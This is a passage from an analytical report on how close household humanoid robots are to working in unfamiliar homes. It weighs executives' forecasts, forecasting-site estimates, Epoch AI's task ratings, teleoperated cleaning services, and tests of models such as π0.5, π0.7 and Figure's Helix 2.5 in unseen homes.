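| Musk, April 2024 | Tesla might sell its Optimus robot to others "by the end of next year" | 2025 | Missed |
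| Musk, July 2024 | High production for other companies, he hoped | 2026 | Almost certainly missed |
| Musk, January 2025 | Several thousand Optimus robots built and doing useful things | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, January 2026 | Optimus on sale to the public | End of 2027 | Not due |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, March 2025 | Humanoids in wide use in factories in less than five years | Early 2030 | Not due |
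| Bernt Børnich, 1X, March 2025 | Tests in at least a few hundred homes | 2025 | Apparently missed: 1X was still taking orders that October, for delivery in 2026 |
| Brett Adcock, Figure AI, December 2025 | Humanoids do unsupervised tasks lasting several days in homes they have never seen | 2026 | Apparently missed: Figure's robots still failed at many whole tasks in its test in new homes |

Only Adcock's claim is close to a forecast of general context-awareness. The others are about building, selling or testing robots, or about factory work. Musk's latest forecast, for example, would be correct if Tesla sold Optimus to the public in 2027, even with remote operators doing most of the thinking.

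Musk's date for selling Optimus has moved back about as fast as time has passed. It was 20 months away in April 2024 and 23 months away in January 2026. Fortune (2024) reported a delay in July 2024. Six months later, Musk promised that "Things are really going to go ballistic next year" (quoted in the headline of Steiner, 2025, *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*). In early 2026, he predicted that the start of production would be "agonizingly slow" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*).

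Accounts conflict about what the robots were doing by then. Fortune (2026) wrote in March that Optimus was logging paid hours in Tesla's factories, but Musk had told investors in January that Tesla was not yet using the robots there in any material way. His statement deserves more weight because it went against his interest. Tesla's shareholders had approved a pay award for him two months earlier, and one of its targets is delivering a million robots.

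Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that train and run robots, so it gains from investment in humanoids whether or not any particular robot works. His prediction is also vague about what counts as "wide use". The day before he made it, Nvidia announced a robot model and quoted Huang as saying that the age of generalist robotics was already "here".

The boldest claim, which Brooks attributes to the unnamed head of a humanoid company, is that humanoid robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030. The United States has more than 130 million households, so this would mean at least 13 million robots. In October 2025, the estimate from 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was that 3.47 million humanoids would have been sold for domestic tasks worldwide before 2031. Even that would require extraordinary growth. Fortune's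 article on a Bank of America report calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story".

Some company leaders are much more cautious. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that several thought humanoids were overhyped. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the home-robot company Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s, which was the right idea before the technology was ready. These leaders also sell robots or hope to, so their doubts are more informative than the promises.

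### Questions on forecasting websites

Metaculus is a website where volunteers enter probabilities or dates and revise them whenever they like. The site combines these into one estimate, giving more weight to recent answers. Its forecasters have no commercial interest in promoting robots, but few of them build robots.

In June 2026, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 13, 2030, from 19 forecasters. The robot must assemble the computer on its own. The page lists standard components as a reason to expect an earlier date, and millimetre-scale work with several parts at once as a reason to expect a later one. A robot could do this at a bench in an empty room, so the estimate is mainly a forecast about manipulation.

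Matthew Barnett's question about a robot cook requires unfamiliar kitchens. The rules, which Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* reproduces, set these conditions for a public demonstration before 2030:

- The robot cooks in at least three kitchens that were not in its training.
- It makes at least twenty dishes from an ordinary cookbook, each with three or more ingredients and real preparation.
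- It fails on no more than 1% of dishes.
- It takes no more than 130% of a professional cook's time.
- It may spend up to a week learning where things are and how to use them.

These rules are unusually clear, but they have two gaps. Twenty dishes are far fewer than the roughly 300 needed to establish a 1% failure rate. The rules also count a failure only when the dish does not turn out, so a robot that injured someone while cooking a good meal would still pass.

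Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* covers more of general context-awareness than any other question here. The robot must do at least five of six kinds of chore in a variety of homes, need human rescue no more than 5% of the time, and take no more than five times as long as a person. It must also recognize dangers such as fire risks and respond to household members' speech and unspoken cues. The rules do not specify how dangerous the situations or how subtle the cues should be, and the person who wrote the question will decide whether a robot has done enough.

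Other questions cover single feats or prices. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) requires a robot on sale to the public that can change a baby's diaper reliably, safely and unassisted. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new* requires a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000.

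| Question | Site | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate found | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot matches a kindergartner at building with LEGO | Metaculus | September 2026 (in December 2024) | March 2027 (in November 2025) | 219 |
| Robot on sale builds a personal computer | Metaculus | – | August 2030 (in June 2026) | 19 |
| Reliable, general household robot | Metaculus | – | August 2032 (in November 2025) | 53 |
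| General-purpose robots build a small house | Metaculus | – | August 2032 (in December 2026) | 16 |
| Robot on sale changes a diaper | Metaculus | June 2040 (in October 2024) | July 2041 (in November 2025) | 18 |
| Robot under $20,000 learns from video before 2030 | Metaculus | 42% (in October 2025) | 74% (in July 2026) | 112 |
| Reliable, general household robot before 2030 | Manifold | 67% (in January 2025) | 49% (in December 2025) | 640 |

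The estimated probability that an AI will be able to work as a competent cook has hardly changed. It was 27% in October 2024, according to Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, and 26% in 2025, according to Metaculus' question of the same title, which had about 300 forecasters. But the forecasters disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ranged from 12% to 54% in December 2024, according to Metaculus.

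### What the estimates are worth

Forecast dates for the household robot differ widely between sites. Traders on Manifold gave it about even odds of arriving before 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of August 2032 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after June 2038. The two questions have almost the same title, so most of the gap probably comes from who answered. The Manifold price fell by 18 points during 2025, even though companies released many impressive videos that year. Some of that fall is expected as the deadline approaches and no robot has met the question's criteria.

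Diaper changing has by far the latest date in the table and is the only task listed that a robot must perform on another person. The experts in the survey of domestic work likewise expected physical childcare to be automated least. The date for diaper changing moved 13 months later over a 13-month period, but only one forecaster joined in that time, so the change is weak evidence of a trend.

The Metaculus date for building a small house looks much too early compared with the surveys. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2040 for wiring a new house, which is only one part of building most houses. The 16 Metaculus forecasters have seen three more years of progress, and the question's rules may allow a very simple house. Even so, they expect the whole house eight years before the researchers expected the wiring, which suggests that at least one of the two groups had not thought hard about construction.

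The large rise for the $20,000 robot is also hard to interpret. Companies already sold humanoids for less than that in 2025, so the answer depends on what counts as learning a task from video. The Metaculus page lists uncertainty about the rules as a reason to expect a "yes", so part of the 74% reflects how leniently forecasters expect the question to be judged.

Forecasters were more skeptical than Musk about Tesla's robots. In August 2025, the median forecast of 161 people on Metaculus' *When will "Tesla Bots" be available to US consumers?* (2021) was August 2029. By October, it had moved to May 2029 (Metaculus, 2024). They gave roughly a 30% chance of sales by the end of 2027, the date Musk announced three months later. They put the chance of Tesla mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027 at 10% in June 2025 and 18% that October. That estimate later reached 33%, according to Metaculus'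 *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024). Musk missed his targets for 2025, which suggests that the forecasters were right to discount what he said.

The most popular of these questions is nominally about general AI, but it includes a robotics test. In February 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had about 1,800 forecasters and a forecast date of April 2033. A single system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine, pass tests of knowledge and programming, and control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions. Current AI systems do well on the knowledge and programming tests, so the date now depends mainly on the conversation and the assembly. The kit has many small parts, but having instructions makes the task easier, and the robot doesn't have to work in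 a home with people.

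## What robots do in working use

Robots already do a good deal of paid work without anyone controlling them. Most of it is moving around, as in delivery and inspection, or simple handling in places that engineers have arranged for the robot. In February 2026, Epoch AI rated robots on 14 practical tasks and found only two in full commercial use, warehouse picking and underwater inspection. Several companies have since started sending humanoid robots to clean private homes, but people operate them remotely for much of the work, so the ratings have changed less than news coverage might suggest.

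### Fourteen tasks, five levels

Yann Rivière, a professional forecaster, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, chose tasks that were economically important, used skills with other applications, and had enough demonstrations to assess. For each task, they took the best robot, whatever its shape, and looked at how often it succeeded, how fast it was compared with a person, what it cost, and whether it coped with new objects and places. They excluded robots under remote control and robots that follow a script, such as an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times.

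Each task got one of five ratings:

- Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled places.
- Pilot: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of operations.
- Production: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality.

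| Task | Rating, February 2026 | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying fragility and weight | Production | Robots do this in Amazon and Gap warehouses |
| Maneuver underwater | Production | A $45,000 drone inspects sites down to 300 metres |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Paying customers, in small zones of a few cities |
| Transport a person in a building | Pilot | Self-driving wheelchairs at Narita Airport, possibly on fixed routes |
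| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | A one-hour uncut demonstration, four times slower than a worker |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use only for uniform items |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in new homes, but often not at the first try |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Robots use exposed ports, not a cramped case |
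| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | A robot turned a key, but only in locks it may have trained on |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | One robot poured water on the leaves and the floor |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had taken a bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
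| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A person did all the screwing |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | No robot had made pasta or a salad |

By these ratings, robots were doing real work in all three navigation tasks but in only one of the eleven tasks that mainly involve handling objects.

The ratings depend heavily on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. For the cooking task, a robot has to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. A robot that made one excellent sandwich for paying customers every day would fall well short of that. The top level also requires proven economic value, so a robot that did a job perfectly at ten times the cost of a person would not reach it.

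Some of the evidence on reliability is indirect. The makers of underwater drones publish no official failure rates, so Epoch AI infers a success rate well above 99% from several years of commercial use. The inference seems reasonable because the drones are expensive and a failure could mean losing one at sea. It would be weaker for delivery robots, which occasionally get stuck in the middle of a road, because someone can go and fetch them.

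### Picking in a warehouse

Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles books, bottles and bags of Skittles, adjusting its grip to avoid crushing fragile items. It works at about the same speed as a person and needs no breaks. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people can, but an employee has to bring it to the right container first.

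Roboticists told Epoch AI that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. These are estimates, not audited figures. If a robot handled 300 items an hour, it would fail three times an hour at 99% and about once every three hours at 99.9%. A warehouse can probably tolerate either rate, because Vulcan calls a person when it cannot handle an item.

Vulcan has to judge what an object is like and how hard to squeeze it. Amazon has settled almost everything else in advance. Nobody walks into the robot's area, every item in the pod is there to be moved, and none of them is something a person has put down briefly and will come back to. The robot is good evidence that machines can perceive and grip thousands of kinds of objects, but almost no evidence about whether they can judge what people need.

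The battery maker CATL also reports that humanoid robots in its factories plug connectors into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability. The connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag and are usually very hard for robots to handle, but robots on a production line handle the same few connectors repeatedly. Epoch AI still put cabling a PC in the second-lowest category, because no robot had worked inside a cramped case where it could see little of what it was doing.

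### Folding towels

DYNA Robotics has the best record of commercial folding. In one test, its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Through a company called Monster Laundry, it then folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. At the napkin test's pace, one robot running day and night would have folded about 77,000 pieces in that time, so DYNA presumably used several robots or a faster one.

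A 1% rejection rate means about 2,000 badly folded towels, which somebody can fold again. The towels are nearly identical, and every one that arrives is meant to be folded. The one hard problem left is that a towel is limp and lies differently each time, and DYNA's robot handles this well. The company's robots have also folded in an office lobby, a parking lot and an exhibition hall, so the skill does not seem to depend on one room.

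A family's laundry is more varied. Physical Intelligence reports that its robots succeed with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. They take about twenty times as long as a person to deal with an inside-out T-shirt, and someone has to button shirts for them first. A household robot would also need to know whose clothes it was folding and where each person keeps them, and folding 200,000 towels for businesses gives it no practice at that.

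### Cleaning a kitchen

Epoch AI's kitchen task starts after someone has prepared a meal. The robot has to load and start the dishwasher, clean and put away other items, and wipe the food off the cooking surfaces. Robots had done parts of each job by February 2026, but no single robot had done all three.

Figure AI's humanoid had come closest to managing a dishwasher. It loaded and unloaded glasses, bowls and plates, added detergent and started the machine, working about 40% slower than a person. It did not handle forks or knives, and the company had not shown it working in a new kitchen. Physical Intelligence's robots scrubbed a greasy pan, wiped surfaces and put utensils into drawers, and did some of this in homes that were not in the training data. A robot from the company Sunday could handle cutlery but took at least four times as long as a person.

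Rivière and Denain suggest that robots may have less trouble with a new kitchen than with familiar things in an unfamiliar state. Nobody had tested whether these robots could handle a dishwasher that was nearly full, or plates with food dried onto them. When one bowl won't fit in the dishwasher, a person needs skill mainly to choose whether to rearrange the rack, wash the bowl by hand or leave it for the next load, since each of these is easy to do.

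Combining the jobs also lowers reliability. If a robot did each of the three correctly nine times out of ten, and its failures were independent, it would clean the whole kitchen only 73% of the time. The task also does not require anyone else to be in the room, and a robot could pass it without ever having worked in a kitchen that contained a hot pan, a child and a half-eaten meal.

### Controlled or forgiving surroundings

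Epoch AI's main conclusion is that robots work autonomously where their surroundings are controlled or forgiving. A warehouse is controlled because its owner can design it around the robot. The sea is forgiving because an inspection drone touches nothing there, and a small error in its position rarely matters. In the report's example, a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation skills learned in simulation also carry over to the real world more reliably than skills for handling objects.

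This explains why robots could work on Mars and in remote mines before they could do some ordinary household chores. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew 72 times on Mars, where nobody could steer it because radio signals take minutes to arrive. Thousands of driverless trucks haul loads in remote mines. Yet no robot had taken a full bag out of a kitchen bin, tied it and carried it outside. Mars and mines are hard on people, but almost nothing there moves unexpectedly, and people don't leave their belongings lying around as they do in a kitchen.

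A weakness of the rule is that anyone can call a place forgiving after robots have succeeded there. The rule can predict success only if we have a separate measure of how forgiving a place is, such as how large an error the task allows, how often the surroundings change, or how easily someone can correct a mistake. A kitchen does badly on the first two measures but better on the third, as long as nothing is hot or sharp. It is also very forgiving about time, because someone who is out at work will not care that the robot takes five times as long as they would.

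If the rule holds, companies will probably bring robots into homes by choosing chores where mistakes do little harm, such as vacuuming, and by asking families to make conditions more controlled for the others. That could create a large market for household robots well before any of them has general context-awareness.

### Robot cleaners in private homes

| Company | What it offers | Price | What people do |
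|---|---|---|---|
| 1X | NEO, a humanoid to buy or rent, on pre-order in October 2026 | $20,000, or $499 a month | Teleoperate it for chores it doesn't know |
| Tau Robotics, San Francisco | Visits of an hour, usually by two humanoids | From $30 per robot | Operate each robot from a central office, with help from AI |
| Gatsby, San Francisco | A visit of about three hours by one humanoid | $150 | Log in when the robot needs help |
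| 58.com, Beijing | A wheeled robot that arrives with a human cleaner | – | Clean alongside it |

1X has taken orders for NEO since October 2025. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, the company later began full production in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver to private customers by the end of 2026. On October 9, *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) still described the robot as available for pre-order. Two weeks later, the Russian magazine Computerra (2026) wrote that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it.

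According to The Robot Report, 1X said its robot NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from its first day. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it. At first, owners may need this help for most of the housework. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did no tasks autonomously for a Wall Street Journal reporter in 2025, and that it needed an operator for anything as complicated as vacuuming.

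1X later announced a world model that it says lets NEO cope with clutter and changes in lighting. The social robotics researcher Eduardo Sandoval says the company expects a software update to reduce human involvement. A count of how often employees take over in customers' homes would be much better evidence than either claim.

Tau has put robots into more ordinary surroundings than most of its rivals. It announced its service in July 2026 as a pilot for up to 1,000 households. The company says its robots vacuum, clear clutter, wipe surfaces, take out rubbish and move chairs to clean around them (Euronews, 2026). It still accepts only selected applicants, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026).

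A reporter for MIT Technology Review carried out the most useful independent test, booking a cleaning without at first identifying as a journalist. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes the results. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau said heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow. By then, Tau had done only a couple of hundred cleanings. It hopes to reach 1,000 a week in 2027.

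In Beijing, 58.com sends its cleaning robot to homes with a human cleaner. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes a visit where the cleaner, Lin Meiqiong, did the kitchen and the windows. The robot has two mechanical claws and can do some tidying. Lin found the work a little easier. AFP judged such services to be mainly a way for companies to collect data and a novelty for customers.

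### Who decides where to vacuum

Accounts of Tau's robots differ on how much the human operators do. *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* (humanoid.guide) describes staff who monitor the machines. *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (CBS News) describes technicians who supervise the AI and step in when a robot gets stuck. Maxam writes that a person operates each robot with help from AI. A reporter who hosted the robots for MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) knew that every move was streaming to teleoperators a few miles away.

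Tau co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that the company's robot could already vacuum and mop without human help. But her co-founder Alexander Koch told CBS News, "It doesn't know where to vacuum. That's directed by mostly humans at the moment." Both statements can be true if a person chooses the area and the robot then pushes the vacuum cleaner around it. When the robot makes a bed or folds laundry, it copies the movements of a human pilot, which sensors transmit to it.

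So a person supplies much of the judgment when Tau's robot vacuums, and the movements as well when it makes a bed. Koch says the technicians also make sure that residents and robots don't get too close, and can make a robot lie down if something goes wrong. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, warns that a fallen humanoid may thrash about as it tries to get up. "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," he says.

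Koch expects to phase out the technicians in about 2028 or 2029, which implies that Tau's robots will be able to clean without supervision by then. This looks optimistic, and Koch has a company to promote. Waymo's cars still use remote help six years after the company opened its driverless service to the public, and they needed much less of it at the start than Tau's robots do. Goldberg thinks the science needs another decade, or until about 2036, before robots can clean homes effectively, but does not say how well a robot would have to clean to count as effective.

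The number of robots each operator looks after would be a good measure of progress. Tau currently needs about one person per robot. For one person to look after ten robots in ten homes, the robots would have to make most of their own decisions, or at least wait safely until someone was free. The number is also hard to fake for long, because the company has to pay the operators.

### Videos, failure rates and sales

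Companies choose which videos to publish, and many do not disclose whether a person was controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure AI, carried a statement that the robot was autonomous. One had partial labels, five had none, and the site could not check the last. The sample is small, as is the website, and the labels are the companies' own claims. In July, 1X showed NEO's new hands changing a light bulb and picking grapes. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, relays a report from Wired that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely.

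Press coverage can further blur whether a robot is working without human control. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that Gatsby's robot "worked alone in the apartment for about three hours". KG95's *Who's Ready for a Robot Housekeeper?* (2026) explains that human operators can log in to help the robot, so "alone" may mean only that nobody else was in the apartment.

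Companies publish failure rates less often than videos, and the rates they do publish come mostly from tests they designed themselves. Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of Holson's 15 household challenges, but Epoch AI notes that their success rate across those tasks averaged only about 52%, which a video of one good attempt would not show. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. That figure is hard to compare with results from a cleaning service, where a human operator can finish what the robot cannot. Driverless taxis have a much better public record because California collects figures on them, but there is no equivalent for home robots.

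Even accurate records from homes could make robots look safer than they are. If a company had made 200 visits without hurting anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as 1.5% of visits, at the usual 95% confidence level. The homes may also be easier than average. The MarketWatch reporter tidied up beforehand, put away the mail, and kept the robots out of the bedroom and bathroom. A robot may also have never harmed a child only because there were no children in the homes where it worked.

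Sales depend on demand as well as ability, so they can overstate or understate what robots can do. Tau charges $60 for an hour with two robots. That leaves $30 per operator to cover wages, transport and machines that cost about $50,000 each to build, so Tau can hardly be making money. MarketWatch reports that Tau set the price with data collection in mind, so part of what it gets from customers is footage of their homes. Rivière and Denain think a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could sell widely at around $20,000. An American who pays $175 for a cleaner every week would recover that in a little over two years. Plenty of families might buy such a robot even though failing at one job in ten would make it far from dependable.

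A capable robot may still sell poorly because buyers are waiting for lower prices or safety approval. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses and factories, took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). It had three robots at its main customer. It also had a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the buyer is a related party and shipping does not begin until 2027.

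Counts of robots in use depend on what "use" means. Barclays estimates that customers deployed 15,000 humanoids in 2025, 90% of them in industrial settings. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, puts installations at about 20,000 but thinks only a few thousand robots are really working and that people bought most of the others for entertainment. These estimates are hard to reconcile unless many of Barclays' industrial robots are in trials or idle. Zhou sells parts to the industry and has little reason to play down its success, so his lower figure for working robots deserves some weight.

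Tesla still doesn't sell a humanoid robot. Musk now says the remaining problems with Optimus are its hands, durability and AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

### The ratings in December 2026

Under Epoch AI's rule that robots must work without human control, events since February give no firm reason to change any of the 14 ratings. If the rule allowed remote operators, four household tasks would move up to the pilot level, because companies now do them in customers' homes.

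| Task | February 2026 | December 2026, robot alone | December 2026, operators allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No change | Pilot |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No change | Probably pilot |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | No change | Pilot |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | No change | Pilot |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Possibly significant limits in lab | Significant limits in lab |

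Tau claims that its robots can vacuum and mop alone. Even if that is completely true, it would not affect the ratings, because neither chore is among the 14. Disc-shaped robot vacuums have been sold for more than twenty years.

Laundry arguably also deserved a pilot rating in February. DYNA's robots were folding towels for paying clients, which fits Epoch AI's description of real work within a limited range. Rivière and Denain gave it a lower rating because the task they had defined covers a family's mixed clothes. The lower rating seems right for anyone interested in homes, but an investor in commercial laundries would reasonably prefer the higher one.

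Cooking is the task most likely to change for a robot working alone. In February no robot had gone much beyond single skills such as grilling meat or making a peanut butter sandwich. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026), published on December 5, describes a video in which one of Tau's humanoids makes Koch a burger from start to finish and then cleans up. Tau filmed the video in one continuous take, and it plays at four times normal speed. The single take rules out hidden cuts between failed attempts, but earlier takes may have gone badly.

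If nobody was controlling the robot, it made a complete meal rather than part of one, and cooking should move up a level. It should move up only one level because the robot has not yet learned new recipes from a few examples. But Tau's cleaning robots have human operators, so its cooking robot may have had one too. A video that showed the operators' desks while the robot made a sandwich would be more informative.

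## Experiments in unfamiliar homes and scenes

Robots can now do a few practised chores in homes they have never seen, and two company tests suggest that they do them about as well as in places where engineers had collected data. They still fail much more often than a person would, and they do even worse at tasks nobody has trained them for. Hardly any experiments with real robots test whether they can work out what the people in a home want.

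A place can be unfamiliar in four ways, and success with one kind of novelty is weak evidence about the others.

| What is new | Example in the kitchen | Evidence from real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Room | The sink is on the other side | Fairly good for about six chores, from some three dozen homes |
| Object | A plate unlike any in the training data | Fairly good for picking up and putting away, weaker for handles and appliances |
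| Task | Nobody has trained the robot to use an air fryer | Thin: some short tasks, and a few long ones with coaching |
| Social situation | The diner has gone to answer the door | Almost none |

### A hundred training homes

Physical Intelligence released the model π0.5 in April 2025 to test whether varied training would let a robot work in a new home. The company recorded about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes. It added recordings of fixed robot arms in other homes and of various robots in laboratories, and captioned images and questions from the web. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the model first writes a short next step, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces about a second of movements to carry it out.

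*π0.5* (2025) tested robots with two arms and simple pincer grippers in three real homes that were not in the training data. Researchers told the robots to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer or clothes in a laundry basket. The paper reports consistent success in all three homes, based on ten attempts at each task. However, the score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that moved half the dishes got about 50%, and a robot could score well while rarely finishing a job.

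Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.5* (2025) reports a success rate of 83% in familiar conditions and 94% when the robot had to put unfamiliar kinds of objects in a drawer. The second test was probably easier, since novelty presumably didn't help. Without the web data, success with unfamiliar objects fell to 74%, while success in familiar conditions hardly changed. Without the recordings of fixed arms in other homes, success with unfamiliar objects fell to 31%.

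In the most informative experiment, the researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 homes. Every version got the same number of distinct examples, so those trained on more homes had more variety but not more data. When tested on four chores in mock kitchens and bedrooms, the versions' average score generally rose with the number of homes.

The researchers also trained a model on data from the test rooms, to measure how well the robot could do if the rooms were not new to it. The version trained on 104 locations did about equally well. A third model, which had data from the test rooms but lacked the wider mixture of training data, did much worse than either, so broad experience mattered more for these four chores than having seen the room.

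This result favors early forecasts, since a company can afford to collect data in a hundred homes. But "about equally well" is a loose standard. The paper's other comparisons used ten attempts per chore, and if this one did too, it could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points. Small gaps will also matter more as robots improve. Hardly anyone will notice if a robot's success rate falls from 80% to 79% in a new room, but a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of failures.

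The robots had many other problems. They could not work some drawer handles, and an arm sometimes blocked the robot's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. One robot opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. The model also had little memory, which it would need to keep track of where a family stores things.

The robot did slightly worse when a human expert chose each step and π0.5 only produced the movements than when the model did both, so choosing the next step was apparently not a major problem. However, when the instruction is to put the dishes in the sink, the next step is usually to pick up another dish, so the result doesn't show that the model could decide whether to move a hot pan first.

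### Thirty rented homes

Figure AI ran a larger test in September 2026, which produced the 56% success rate mentioned earlier. According to Adcock (2026), Figure's founder, the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid work there without new training. It published four hours of video.

The robot had learned all three chores elsewhere, and the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it. An AI model and then a person checked the toys, towels and bedding against the training data to rule out duplicates. Staff scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the beds before each trial. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The results below come from 박 (2026), *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

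| Chore | Required for success | Helix 2.5 | Same design without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put away toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make a bed | Pillows and quilt corners in place, quilt spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |

The last column shows a model trained only on examples of the three chores. Helix 2.5 trained first on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behavior, and then on the same examples. Since everything else was equal, the comparison is strong evidence that a robot can learn from records of people, which cost much less to collect than teleoperation data. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Figure ran the evaluation blind. It adds that Helix 2.5, with half as much data for the chores, matched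 the success rate of the company's previous model at a single site where that model had training data. This agrees with the π0.5 result that performance need not fall much in a new room.

These numbers depend heavily on the scoring rule. If the robot is equally likely to succeed with every toy and its failures are independent, clearing all 14 toys 40% of the time requires about 94% success per toy. On a partial-credit scale like the one for π0.5, the same robot might have scored in the nineties. To clear the whole room 99% of the time, it could fail on only about one toy in 1,400.

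Figure chose the homes and the chores, and all the homes were in one region. It also used a separate version of the model for each chore, so the robot never had to look at a room and decide what needed doing. According to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

### Tasks nobody taught the robot

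Physical Intelligence set more ambitious goals for new tasks with π0.7, released in April 2026. The model's training data included failed and clumsy attempts, which the company labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot is in use, engineers ask the model for the highest quality and no mistakes, so it can learn from the bad attempts without copying them. A second model can generate a picture of how the scene should look in a few seconds, which gives the robot a visual goal as well as a verbal one.

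In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested how well the model of that name followed instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In 14 scenarios, the robots got sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying things away or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 did. It also did better with indirect requests, such as picking up the object someone would use to eat soup.

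The researchers then gave it tasks for which they had deliberately collected no robot data.

| Task | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Press a French press plunger, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe headphones, spin a desk fan | A single instruction | Strong performance |
| Load a sweet potato into an air fryer | A single instruction | Part of the task, after a few false starts |
| Load or empty an air fryer, toast a bagel | A person gives each step in words | Much better than earlier models |
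| Five new tasks, after the model had trained on records of such coaching | None during the task | About as good as with live coaching |

Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% for new tasks and for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them, and often above 90% for tasks in the training data. The air-fryer result in the second row comes from Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π0.7* (2026).

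The coaching results suggest that the robot could often make the necessary movements but lacked a plan. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a researcher named Shi recalls an early air-fryer experiment in which the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after she spent about half an hour improving the explanation of the task. This is one anecdote from someone who worked on the model, but such a large change is hard to explain if the robot's hands were the main problem. The result is encouraging for forecasters because general AI models already plan tasks well in words. However, the person who rewrites the explanation supplies some of the judgment that general context-awareness requires.

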